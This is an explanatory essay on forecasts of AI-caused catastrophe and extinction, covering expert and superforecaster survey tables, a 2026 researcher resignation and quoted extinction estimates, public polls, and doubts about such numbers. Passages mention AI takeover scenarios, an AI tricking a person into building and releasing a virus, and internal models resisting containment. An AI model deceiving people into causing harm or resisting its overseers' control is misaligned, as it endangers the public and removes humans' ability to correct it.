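In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a larger group, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. A year later, it asked the group about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts if AI progress is slow and if it is rapid. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives their median forecasts without assuming a pace of progress.

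| Who answered, and what they assumed | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The second row is the most relevant to superintelligence, because "rapid" means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Even in that scenario, the median expert thought there was a 90% chance of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. A takeover that killed few people would not count as a catastrophe here, so the table doesn't show how likely the experts thought one was.

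Most of the panel also thinks very capable AI is decades away. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to outperform the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job by 2050, if that happens this century at all. The first and third rows therefore carry less weight for readers who expect such AI by 2028.

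Superforecasters' long-run estimates have hardly changed. In the institute's 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe of this size by 2100, and in 2026 they gave 2.4%. But their estimate for 2030 rose tenfold, from 0.01% to 0.1%.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study by the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe within five years if nothing changed. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a swarm that did the damage to the internet that Amodei describes would qualify, even if people switched everything back on a week later.

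### The dispute of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

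Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic and did not resign, backed him up. In a post quoted in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), Hubinger wrote of human extinction, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade."

Coxon gave a deadline of about 2030 but no percentage, and Hubinger gave a percentage with a deadline of about 2036. Press accounts soon combined the two into a claim neither man had made. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes to Anthropic researchers a chance above 10% "this decade", and Shendruk changes Hubinger's deadline to 2030.

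Other specialists have estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70% within three years unless governments regulate AI or companies slow down together. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also says that nobody knows how to estimate the chance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke about loss of control instead of extinction. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of losing control irreversibly "in the very near term".

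These estimates are far above the institute's medians. Hubinger's probability that everyone dies by 2036 was at least five times the median expert's probability that a tenth of humanity dies by 2050. He works with unreleased models and may know things that the panel doesn't. He also chose a career in preventing this disaster, which people who think it very unlikely seldom do.

The journalist Carl Franzen takes the opposite view in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that people would have comparably powerful AIs on their side. He is more afraid of what other people will do with AI. His first argument relies on a link between intelligence and goals that Pinker and Russell both reject. The second is better, provided that those AIs would actually side with people.

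Specialists also disagree about whether an AI could get a deadly virus made, Scripps News reports in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project points out that scientists already ask AI which experiments to run, and he can easily imagine a much cleverer system tricking someone into building and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a Carnegie Mellon professor with doctorates in microbiology and computer science, thinks such a virus probably wouldn't work, because its parts have to come together in the right order, at the right temperature and in the right environment, and one mistake ruins it.

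Doubts inside the companies persisted, and on 24 November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training. "Many" is imprecise, but staff who have watched a model resist containment know more about that behavior than about the odds of extinction by 2036.

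### Who gains from the warnings

Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, compared the September warnings to the plot of a science fiction film and urged caution about trusting the industry's account. James O'Sullivan of University College Cork had already raised a similar suspicion in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), where he observes that the people predicting superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it. He argues that their warnings make them look like humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge investment, little regulation and the power to decide. The warnings also, he argues, draw attention away from people whom AI already harms, such as warehouse workers under constant algorithmic surveillance.

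The charge is more plausible against some people than others. A chief executive who warns that his product is dangerously powerful is also advertising its power, and investors may notice only the advertisement. Coxon, however, gave up his job and insisted that his warning was "not a marketing stunt". The companies would also lose money if governments acted on calls to slow development, though O'Sullivan could answer that large companies can afford rules that ruin small ones.

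A motive for saying something doesn't make it false. Motive matters most when a claim rests on the speaker's word, as Hubinger's 10% does, since nobody else can check how he arrived at it. It matters much less for the British government's tests of hacking or Russell's argument about the coffee robot, which anyone can examine. AI researchers also have a motive to doubt the danger, because few people want to believe that their life's work might kill everyone.

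### What the public says

Public First polled about 2,100 American adults for Politico in mid-September 2026, asking how great a risk there was of AI destroying humanity. 72news.ru's *Опрос Politico показал опасения американцев перед искусственным интеллектом* reports that 17% thought it almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk, 26% a moderate one, 15% a very small one and 7% none. Headlines reported that 63% saw a real risk, but that figure includes those who chose "moderate". Without them, it is 37%. Kommersant's *Politico* adds that 48% wanted a pause in developing advanced AI and 31% wanted development to continue.

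*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that 53% of 1,770 American adults polled by YouGov in October 2025 thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. Yet in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median member of the public gave only a 35% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, even though that threshold covers far smaller disasters than human extinction. The samples differ and YouGov set no deadline, but people who answered "somewhat likely" were probably expressing unease more than estimating a probability.

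Fear of AI doesn't seem to stop people from using it. In the YouGov poll, 63% thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control, and 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. A poll showing that people fear AI is therefore poor evidence that they would refuse to obey it.

### How far to trust the numbers

The way a question is asked can greatly change people's estimates. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated AI's risk to humanity. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave estimates nearly a million times lower than those who didn't. Specialists may be less easily swayed, but nobody has a record of correct predictions about human extinction.

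Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average chance of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, while specialists gave 24.6%. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, but it was already solving such problems in 2026. Forecasts for 2025 were more accurate, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* says they were about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue.

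This is a good reason to expect capable AI sooner than the median forecast. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration already expected very capable AI, and their doubts were about what it could do to the world. But superforecasters earned their reputation mainly by forecasting geopolitics, and their AI forecasts have so far been less accurate than those of the specialists they disagree with.

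Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Hubinger's estimate can hardly be disproved. Suppose one person gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance and another gives it 0.1%. If humanity survives past that date, the first person had given survival a 90% chance and the second 99.9%. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two forecasts should then favour the second by only about 53 to 47.
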